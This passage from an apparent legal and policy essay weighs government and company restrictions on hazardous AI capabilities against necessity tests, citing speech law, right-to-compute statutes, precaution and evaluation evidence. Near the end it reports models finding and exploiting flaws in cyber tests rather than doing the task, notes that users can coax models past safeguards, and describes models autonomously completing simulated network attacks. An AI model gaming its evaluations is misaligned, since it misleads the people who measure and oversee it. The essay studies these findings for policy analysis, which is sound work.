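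The main objection to marginal risk is that its baseline changes with every release. If each new model makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. The gpt-oss researchers raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. A legislature could address it by writing a rule for a whole class of models and measuring each one against what people could do on a fixed date. Such a rule would also be less underinclusive, since it would cover comparable rival models.

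Marginal risk can also favour restriction, because a model adds the most risk when it is well ahead of everything else people can use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open-weight releases that surpass the best closed models. Because the added risk falls as rivals catch up, this reasoning supports a temporary restriction on the leading model more readily than letting one party hold a capability exclusively and permanently.

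### Resilience and non-proliferation

*AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known statement of the wider case. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that policy should focus on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They contrast this with non-proliferation, which uses licences, bans on open-weight models and concentrated control to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

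Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is the internet. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, but governments did not restrict who could own a computer. The defence came from better browsers and operating systems, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and have been freely available. Defenders benefited from them because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to get past these checks, all of which would also help against attackers who never use AI.

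Those who favour milder measures think non-proliferation would be hard to enforce and fragile. Many organisations already know how to train AI models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive rules to limit access to a capability. If many services depended on the same model, one flaw could expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A theft or a cheaper training method could also suddenly make the capability widely available, and a society that had relied on its scarcity would have weak defences.

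The benefit of exclusive control also depends on how long it lasts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, reports that open-weight models have been 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months. In the invented example, moving from vetted access to an exclusive holder cut the annual risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If a comparable open-weight model appeared after six months, the total reduction would be about 0.05 points, or one catastrophe avoided in 2,000 such cases. A government could try to prolong the benefit by also banning open-weight models, but the burden would be much heavier, and foreign developers might ignore the ban.

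Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience takes time and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and the United States government is not good at the long, coordinated work of improving them. Earlier transitions were painful too, as when teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. If a dangerous capability becomes public in six months and hospitals need three years to prepare, patients will be at risk in the meantime, even if resilience is enough in the long run.

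The claim that defences against ordinary bioterrorism will work against AI-assisted attacks too is also weak because AI could increase the number of attempts. Suppose DNA suppliers catch 95% of dangerous orders. If ten people try, the expected number who get through is 0.5. If AI raises the number of attempts to a thousand, the expected number rises to 50 with the same screening. Existing defences might therefore stop the same share of attempts and still leave an intolerable risk.

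Other critics reject the claim that AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. This objection does less to weaken the argument about misuse, because Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Faster progress would still leave less time to build defences. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the premise but suggests that the policy conclusions may be right, because it is even more important not to slow down defenders if AI is abnormal.

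Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that some resilience measures they favour, such as encouraging open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but an open release is hard to reverse.

Courts would also have to decide whether resilience counts as an available alternative. A government can restrict a model with one order, but it cannot patch every hospital's software by itself. The Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Ashcroft*. The government argued that Congress could not make parents install filters, and the Court replied that Congress could encourage them to. An American government would probably have to explain why funding and incentives for hospitals would not work in time. If it had never offered any, *McCullen* would count against it.

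### Access for defenders and the public

Early access is meant to address the timing problem by letting security teams use a strong model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. Kapoor and Narayanan call both this project and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted testing to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which often have nobody on staff who could use the results.

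Early access is a temporary form of vetted access, so it leaves most people waiting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes a broader view of who needs powerful models. In its 2026 statement, it argues that AI rules should be "no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public" and that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models. EFF helped win recognition in the 1990s that computer code can be speech, though whether model weights can be too is a separate dispute. It also argues that even if Mythos was a modest improvement on existing technology, others were already catching up, so export controls kept good tools from defenders without making anyone much safer.

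EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation. Its factual claim about Mythos is open to challenge, because a rival that is closing the gap has not yet closed it, and a few months may give defenders the time they need. Its argument about expression is also weaker against a narrow rule, because people could still use the model for anything the rule doesn't cover. But that response doesn't apply to a rule that removes a whole model, as the June 2026 order did.

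### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has put much of this view into law. In April 2025 it became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers official rules and practices that limit people's freedom "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act includes the least restrictive means test in its definition of a compelling interest, which must be one that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means".

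Montana's definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it would cover a downloaded AI model. The main effect is stricter review: an ordinary safety rule would normally need only a rational basis, but in Montana a rule that limits private computing must pass something close to strict scrutiny, even if running a model is not speech.

The Act binds the state government, its agencies, counties and cities. It does not bind private companies and expressly leaves federal law unchanged, so it gave Montana users no protection against the June 2026 order.

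Most of the wording matches the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative policy group. Its sister organisation, ALEC Action, argues in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that such a law makes government address illegal conduct instead of regulating the tool. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet businesses, complained to New Hampshire legislators that regulators often demand zero risk when realistic safeguards would be enough.

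The Act goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. It counts a "condition," "test" or "permit" as a government action if the requirement restricts the normal use of computing. Opponents of concentrated control propose mandatory safety tests as one of the milder measures, but in Montana such a test could face the same demanding review as an outright ban.

The Act doesn't define "lawful purposes". The phrase could refer to the user's aim, in which case someone who runs a banned model to protect her own network still has a lawful purpose. It could also exclude any use that the law bans, in which case the Act wouldn't protect her. The first reading makes more sense, because the second would let any ban escape review, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

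Other states were slower to act in 2026. By late April, LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) had counted five right-to-compute proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, and warned that most would impose a very high legal standard on local governments.

| State | Proposal | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | The House passed it in March 2026; the Senate sent it for further study in May, and it did not become law |
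| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Failed |
| Ohio | HB 392 | A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026 |
| South Carolina | H 4657 | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to committee |
| Virginia | HB 1521 | A committee postponed it to the next session in February 2026 |

The New Hampshire dates come from the New Hampshire General Court's docket for *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and the Ohio date from FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Mackinac Center, which supports such laws, reported South Carolina's progress in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026). The article also says Montana requires a shutdown mechanism for AI systems, but the enacted text requires only a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that certain AI systems control.

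### A state ban on a hazardous model

Suppose a Montana agency bans everyone except one state laboratory from running an open-weight model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself. A security consultant in Billings, who has been using the model to find weaknesses in her clients' networks with their permission, challenges the ban.

The model is a computational resource, the ban restricts its use, and her purpose is lawful on the sensible reading. The agency might argue that she must also prove a violation of her constitutional rights, because the operative section describes the restrictions it covers as infringing "fundamental rights to property and free expression". She would answer that the legislature's findings apply the test to any restriction on lawful private computing.

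Protecting hospitals and power grids from attack should count as a compelling interest. It isn't among the Act's examples, which include fraud and harmful deepfakes, but the list is not exhaustive. The word "demonstrably" would require evidence, but the agency would not have to wait for a real attack. It could cite trials in which people with the model broke into test networks much more often than people with existing tools.

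The agency would have more trouble with the less restrictive alternatives. Breaking into networks without permission is already a crime, and the agency could instead require the consultant to register, keep logs or run the model on an isolated network. The agency might reply that criminals would ignore those rules, but they would ignore the ban too, and attackers in another state or country could run the same model against a Montana hospital without breaking any Montana rule. The consultant should win, because a ban within one state would do little to prevent attacks, and helping the hospital fix its software would probably protect it better.

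Her case would be much weaker if the legislature had passed the ban itself. The Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can override it by stating that the ban applies regardless. She would then have to rely on the Montana constitution, which the courts interpret. The Act also contains no express right to sue, so she might have to ask a court for a declaration or raise the Act as a defence after the agency had acted against her. Virginia's bill, by contrast, would have let individuals sue government bodies for violations (BillTrack50, 2026).

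## The case that these tests should not govern AI restrictions

Montana requires officials to meet a strict test before they limit private computing, but several scholars would keep demanding tests out of AI regulation. Some argue that limits on AI models don't touch any protected right. Others accept that rights are involved but think that a government facing a possible catastrophe cannot wait for the proof that courts want. A practical objection is that companies, which the tests do not bind, now decide who gets some of the most dangerous capabilities.

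### Whether code is speech

The American dispute over model weights grew out of lawsuits about encryption software in the 1990s. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, and another program converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Training software, not a programmer, produces model weights by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and even an expert learns almost nothing by reading them.

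*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reviews the encryption cases. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish the source code of his encryption algorithm, Snuffle, or the paper describing it. Bernstein won in the district court and again in the Ninth Circuit, which reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The Ninth Circuit expressly excluded object code from its ruling. It later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled, so the opinion has no legal force.

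Other courts followed its reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also about encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit said the same about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and burdened speech only incidentally. *Corley* is more useful to a government that wants to restrict AI, because it shows that a court can treat code as speech and still apply only intermediate scrutiny.

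Rozenshtein thinks model weights are not speech, because people use them to make a computer run a model and hardly ever to communicate with each other. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that the best way to explain how a padlock works is to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, every object would be speech about itself. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies sharing weights as conduct. On this view, a ban on publishing weights would normally need only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim, and courts would not ask whether vetted access would serve that aim as well.

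The most recent appeals ruling on the subject, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), gives this view some support. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. A law that let only license holders receive model weights would have much the same structure. The court held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use", as quoted by the gun-rights website Bearing Arms (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that Defense Distributed lost because it had not presented enough facts to show its code was expressive.

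The ruling may not last. The court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), but in August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". A publisher of weights could also supply the kind of facts that the gun company left out, such as evidence that researchers study the weights to learn how a model represents ideas.

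Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion for language models. He separates a system's algorithms, which carry out calculations, from its weights, which he regards as data encoding a huge body of human writing that developers selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging other people's speech as expression. Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. He doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the marks on a CD either.

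The CD comparison is not very convincing, because a CD player recovers the song that the musicians recorded, whereas a language model produces sentences that nobody wrote or chose. Paradis concedes that weights do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes this decisive. He also limits his claim to language models. He assumes that a model trained on how proteins fold gets whatever protection scientific data gets, so his argument would help the developer of a specialised biological design tool less.

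### Whether a model's answers are speech

Even if weights are not speech, the text that a model produces might be. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that safety laws must regulate outputs, because nobody understands the rules inside a model well enough to write a law about them. Users can also coax a model past its safeguards. He therefore wants laws to leave a margin for error, for example by penalising a model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, because the same model could probably be talked into explaining the nerve agent VX. He doubts that such a law would survive strict scrutiny after *Ashcroft*.

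He avoids the problem by arguing that an output isn't anyone's protected speech. The developer does not know what the model will say and may disagree with it. The user asked because she wanted something she had not already thought of. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. That leaves people's interest in hearing the output and using it to compose their own speech.

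Courts protect listening and the use of tools for speech less strongly than speech itself. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist in person. The Supreme Court recognised their interest but let the government keep him out. Salib reads the case to mean that a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason is enough to justify a restriction when only listening is at stake. If AI outputs are tools for speech, like loudspeakers, intermediate scrutiny applies.

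In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that listeners have a much stronger right. He relies on cases such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard to receive communist propaganda from abroad. He also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails. He therefore regards outputs as fully protected and would apply strict scrutiny to any rule that depends on their content.

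The courts have not decided whether an LLM's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, wrote that the chatbot company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled. Barthold thinks the judge was plainly wrong, and compares an AI developer to the organisers of a parade, whose event is protected expression even if they let everyone march.

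Most of the rules he attacks concern chatbots that give legal or medical advice or befriend children. A government trying to stop a model from designing viruses would have a far stronger interest under the same test. His use of *Lamont* is more of a problem for supporters of milder measures, because if people may receive information without first identifying themselves to the government, a law requiring identity checks for a public model could also be hard to defend.

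| View | Level of review that follows |
|---|---|
| Rozenshtein: weights are instructions to a machine | Rational basis for a ban on publishing them; intermediate scrutiny if the publication is itself a protest |
| Third Circuit: the First Amendment covers only code with an expressive use | Rational basis for purely functional code; for other code, it depends on the rule |
| Salib: outputs are speech by a speaker without rights | A legitimate and bona fide reason |
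| Salib: outputs are tools for speech | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Paradis: the weights of a language model are pure speech | Strict scrutiny for laws on a model's size, development or release; intermediate scrutiny for laws on algorithms |
| Barthold: outputs are protected speech | Strict scrutiny for rules based on content, and a heavy presumption against prior restraints |

Salib and Paradis disagree less about dangerous answers than the labels for their positions suggest. Paradis thinks existing cases would support a law against generating instructions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder. They disagree mainly about laws that regulate the model itself, such as a licence requirement for every system above a certain size.

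The argument that no right is at stake is strongest for a ban on open-weight release. If Rozenshtein is right, an American court could uphold such a ban without testing whether it is necessary, and the Third Circuit's ruling makes that more likely.

This argument works much less well for rules that concentrate control. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using a model, but he isn't worried because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through the cloud without needing the weights. A rule that reserved a model for one holder would end their cloud access too. His argument also leaves research papers and human-readable source code protected. A government that wanted to keep a capability exclusive would probably have to stop other people from publishing the methods for building it, and would then face the law of prior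 restraint whether or not weights are protected.

Salib's version has a similar limit. Intermediate scrutiny requires the government to leave people ample other ways to communicate. A rule against instructions for nerve agents easily meets that requirement, but a rule that withdraws a whole model because of one capability may not.

The argument that model weights are not speech has little force outside the United States. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business as well as expression, so a European legislature would have to justify its restriction even if every American court accepted the argument.

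### When proof would come too late

A test that makes the state prove its case favours doing nothing while the evidence is incomplete, which is hard to accept if the first accident could be a pandemic. Druzin and colleagues compare this position with that of small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

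This concern takes legal form in the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. International treaties have since applied the idea to chemicals, biotechnology and food.

Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle demands. Its mildest form only permits a state to act before the science is settled, while a stronger form obliges it to. The strongest form reverses the burden of proof, so that a developer would have to show that its model is safe before releasing it. Only this reversal would displace the necessity test, because the state would no longer have to justify its restrictions.

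Druzin and colleagues find it logical to reverse the burden of proof for AI under the precautionary principle, since developers know most about their own products. But they acknowledge that the reversal lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to read the principle that way in a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

A strict reversal of the burden of proof would prohibit almost every general-purpose model, because nobody can prove that such a model will never help a capable attacker. It would prohibit even a government laboratory's own model, since the laboratory would have to prove that no spy could steal the weights and no future minister could misuse them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general form of this objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, arguing that the precautionary principle threatens to forbid "regulation,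 inaction, and every step in between" because each carries some risk.

### Precaution inside the European tests

EU law uses the milder form of the precautionary principle and subjects it to proportionality. Under the European Commission's 2000 communication on the principle, officials should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure they then take must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with measures already taken in similar cases, and open to revision as the science develops. The Commission also wanted officials to examine costs and benefits, although it said that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".

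In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer challenged an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth. The EU's governments feared that resistant bacteria would spread from livestock to people, but Pfizer objected that nobody had proved this. The EU's lower court upheld the ban. As in the barristers' case, governments could act before the danger was fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They needed a scientific assessment, and the data available when they acted had to provide adequate evidence of the risk. They could depart from the opinion of their own scientific committee if they gave scientific reasons.

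Later the same year the court decided *Artegodan*, a case about appetite suppressants that the Commission had ordered off the market. The judges described precaution as a general principle of EU law that puts public health ahead of economic interests, but the companies won. The court held that the Commission had lacked the power to make the order and had no new scientific data about the drugs, only a changed medical opinion about how to judge them.

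Under these rulings, a government could restrict an AI capability before anyone had used it to cause a disaster, but it would need more than a worrying scenario. Druzin and colleagues count human extinction among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

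Such disagreement would not by itself defeat a restriction, because World Trade Organization rulings allow a government to rely on a respected minority of scientists. But the survey measured researchers' beliefs, and *Pfizer* requires data about the danger. Test results on cyberattacks or virology would be much closer to the evidence the court accepted.

Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for extreme cases, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". When people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which nobody can assign a probability, regulators may insist on a large margin of safety and need less evidence that the harm is likely. But they should still choose the least costly means of achieving that margin.

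So Sunstein's principle requires less proof of danger but keeps something close to the necessity test. If nobody could estimate how likely a new model was to help someone make a pandemic virus, the principle would still support keeping its weights private. But if twenty well-guarded laboratories could keep them private as reliably as one, it would favour giving all twenty access, because excluding nineteen would prevent a lot of research without improving safety. A government that preferred one laboratory would have to explain why including the other nineteen would leave too small a margin of safety.

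American speech law has no equivalent to Europe's precautionary principle. In *Brown*, uncertainty about harm counted against the state, and judges have eased the government's burden of proof mainly by deferring to officials on national security. Precaution would therefore change more outcomes in American courts than in European ones. But an American court could adopt Sunstein's principle, accept a serious forecast as enough proof of danger, and still require the government to compare its rule with vetted access.

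### A duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues build on precaution to argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's 2019 guidance on that right, states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered threats to life from sea levels 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has found that states must license and supervise dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near homes, to protect people. Druzin and colleagues reason that states must therefore also supervise a technology that might end human life.

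Legal authority counts against each step of this argument, and its proponents cite much of it themselves. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. The Committee's guidance endorses a precautionary approach in its passage on the environment and climate change, but doesn't extend it to technology in general. In a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. Engineers also understood the dangers of the reservoir and the waste site well.

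Even if the duty exists, it is compatible with the necessity test. In the invented example of the three measures, a duty to keep the yearly risk at or below 0.5% would rule out relying on safeguards alone. A state that went beyond vetted access and limited the capability to an exclusive holder would still have to justify the extra burden.

The duty to assess the danger matters more when the question is whether to act at all. Opponents of AI regulation sometimes propose waiting until regulators know more. A state that accepted the reasoning of Druzin and colleagues could not treat waiting as neutral, because it would have to justify failing to assess the danger.

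### Restrictions that companies choose

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would limit the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. No court has to decide whether either restriction was necessary. A hospital or security firm that OpenAI turned away could perhaps complain under competition or discrimination law, but the judges would then consider market power or unequal treatment, not whether a milder restriction would have been enough.

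The tests are a poor control on concentrated access to AI because they apply to government restrictions and not to private decisions. A company that trains the most capable model and keeps it private has exclusive access without any statute, whereas a government would have to justify ordering the same result.

International human rights law does little to close the gap because, as Druzin and colleagues explain, it places duties on states and no direct legal obligations on companies. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to avoid harming people's rights and to address any harm they cause, but they are not binding. States do have to protect people from private companies, so a court could ask whether a government supervises AI developers adequately, but the company's refusal would still stand. In the United States, Barthold's argument could even shield part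 of the company's choice, since he regards stopping a model from giving hacking instructions as protected editing.

The tests can still serve as an ethical standard. Public health officials have long had a version of them for decisions that courts might never review, such as whether to isolate a patient or report an infection. In 2002 the ethicist James Childress and colleagues set out five conditions under which protecting public health can justify overriding values such as liberty or privacy. The measure must be effective and necessary, and its benefits must outweigh the values it overrides. It must also infringe those values as little as possible, and officials must explain it publicly to the people it affects.

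Childress and colleagues treat necessity and least infringement as separate conditions. Necessity concerns the choice of approach. For example, officials should prefer to offer tuberculosis patients incentives to finish treatment before they consider detaining them. Least infringement applies once officials have chosen an approach, so if they must disclose private information, they should disclose only what the purpose requires. Childress and colleagues do not always expect officials to try the gentler approach first, but officials must believe in good faith that it would fail and be able to give reasons. This standard is easier to satisfy than the one in *McCullen*, and it suits a danger that nobody wants to test by experiment.

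An AI company would have to do a good deal to meet this standard. Suppose a regional hospital asks for access to a model's hacking functions to test its own network, and the company refuses. The refusal is effective only if attackers cannot get similar help elsewhere. It is necessary only if the company has good reason to think that identity checks and monitoring would not prevent misuse. Under the least infringement condition, the company would probably offer a narrower tool, such as a version that works only on systems the hospital has shown it owns. For public justification, the company would have to publish its criteria and explain its refusals, and it should preferably provide some way to appeal.

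One objection to these tests is that refusing to sell an AI capability does not infringe anybody's liberty. Detaining a patient takes away a freedom she already had, whereas a hospital that wants to buy a company's product never had a right to it. This objection is persuasive when there are several suppliers, but less so when only one company offers a capability that attackers may soon obtain, because the hospital then cannot protect its patients properly without that company's help. The scarcer the capability, the more the company's decision resembles a government's and the better its reasons should be.

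The standard also applies to a decision to release a model. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. To meet the same conditions, it would have to show that the benefits justify that risk and that a supervised release would not have achieved most of those benefits.

Even with an ethical code, the company still judges whether its own restrictions are justified. It may turn away small hospitals because checking them costs more than they would pay, and call this a safety measure. Public health officials can be self-interested too, but they answer to elected governments and, when they detain someone, to judges. A company could partly make up for this by letting an outside panel review its refusals and publish how many it overturned. But unless a law required the panel, the company could abolish it whenever the panel's decisions became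 expensive.

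## What evidence would show that the danger is grave enough

The precautionary principle requires less than the causal proof demanded in *Brown*, but it still requires some evidence that an AI capability is dangerous. The evidence so far comes from tests of models, trials in which people use them, real incidents, and the developers' own assessments.

### What models can do in a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the most detailed results on hacking. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

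In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on systems that run industrial machinery.

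| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The results on The Last Ones don't prove that the newer version is better, because ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with 31% to 83%. But even a low success rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

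That calculation assumes that an attacker loses nothing by failing. This was true in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but in many real networks a failed attempt would alert somebody. AISI also gave the model network access at the start, which a real attacker has to obtain. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A government could use this finding to show a danger to poorly protected organisations, including many hospitals, but would need other evidence to show a danger to a well-guarded power grid.

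The simulated attacks also don't measure uplift, because AISI didn't compare people using the model with people using only public tools. The model mainly saves experts time, but it gives novices an ability they never had.

Test scores can be too low or too high. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, so the results probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do. But AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A court should therefore ask for the record of each successful attempt, to check that the model attacked the network and didn't exploit a flaw in the test.

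This kind of evidence also goes out of date quickly. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, measured by the time an expert would need, that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the current length is about six times what a year-old result shows. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its set of shorter tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer use the set to measure how much better the next model is.

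The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has testified that today's cyber capabilities follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump, but it described the risks to critical infrastructure as credible. The dispute over whether capabilities are following a trend matters most for how long a court can rely on a finding. Evidence that a model can carry out an attack stays valid until defences improve, but evidence that the best models cannot may be obsolete within months.

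### The laboratory trial that found no significant uplift

Biology has better evidence on uplift, from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

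The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

Opponents of restrictions could cite this as proof that AI models don't help novices, but the trial was too small to show that. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

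n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the models had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%:

n = 7.84 × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317

The trial by Hong and colleagues needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had. Because they tested only whether the models helped, the requirement falls to about 250, still more than three times what they had. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which 75 people per group would have been enough, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

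The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model designed after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

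A government would have trouble winning an American speech case with this trial alone, because the trial does not establish that the models helped novices. A developer could not use it to prove that its model is safe either. However, the trial makes it hard to argue that the models of mid-2025 made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

### How much the trial says about newer models

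The main reason to doubt that the result still holds is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA assembly task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right fragments and assembly method, a step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and method in their last attempt, which makes the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41%.

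This suggests that lack of practical skill explained less of the failure than it seemed. The 41% may be too high, because people who made the right choices on the computer may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and think a repeat of the trial could find greater uplift.

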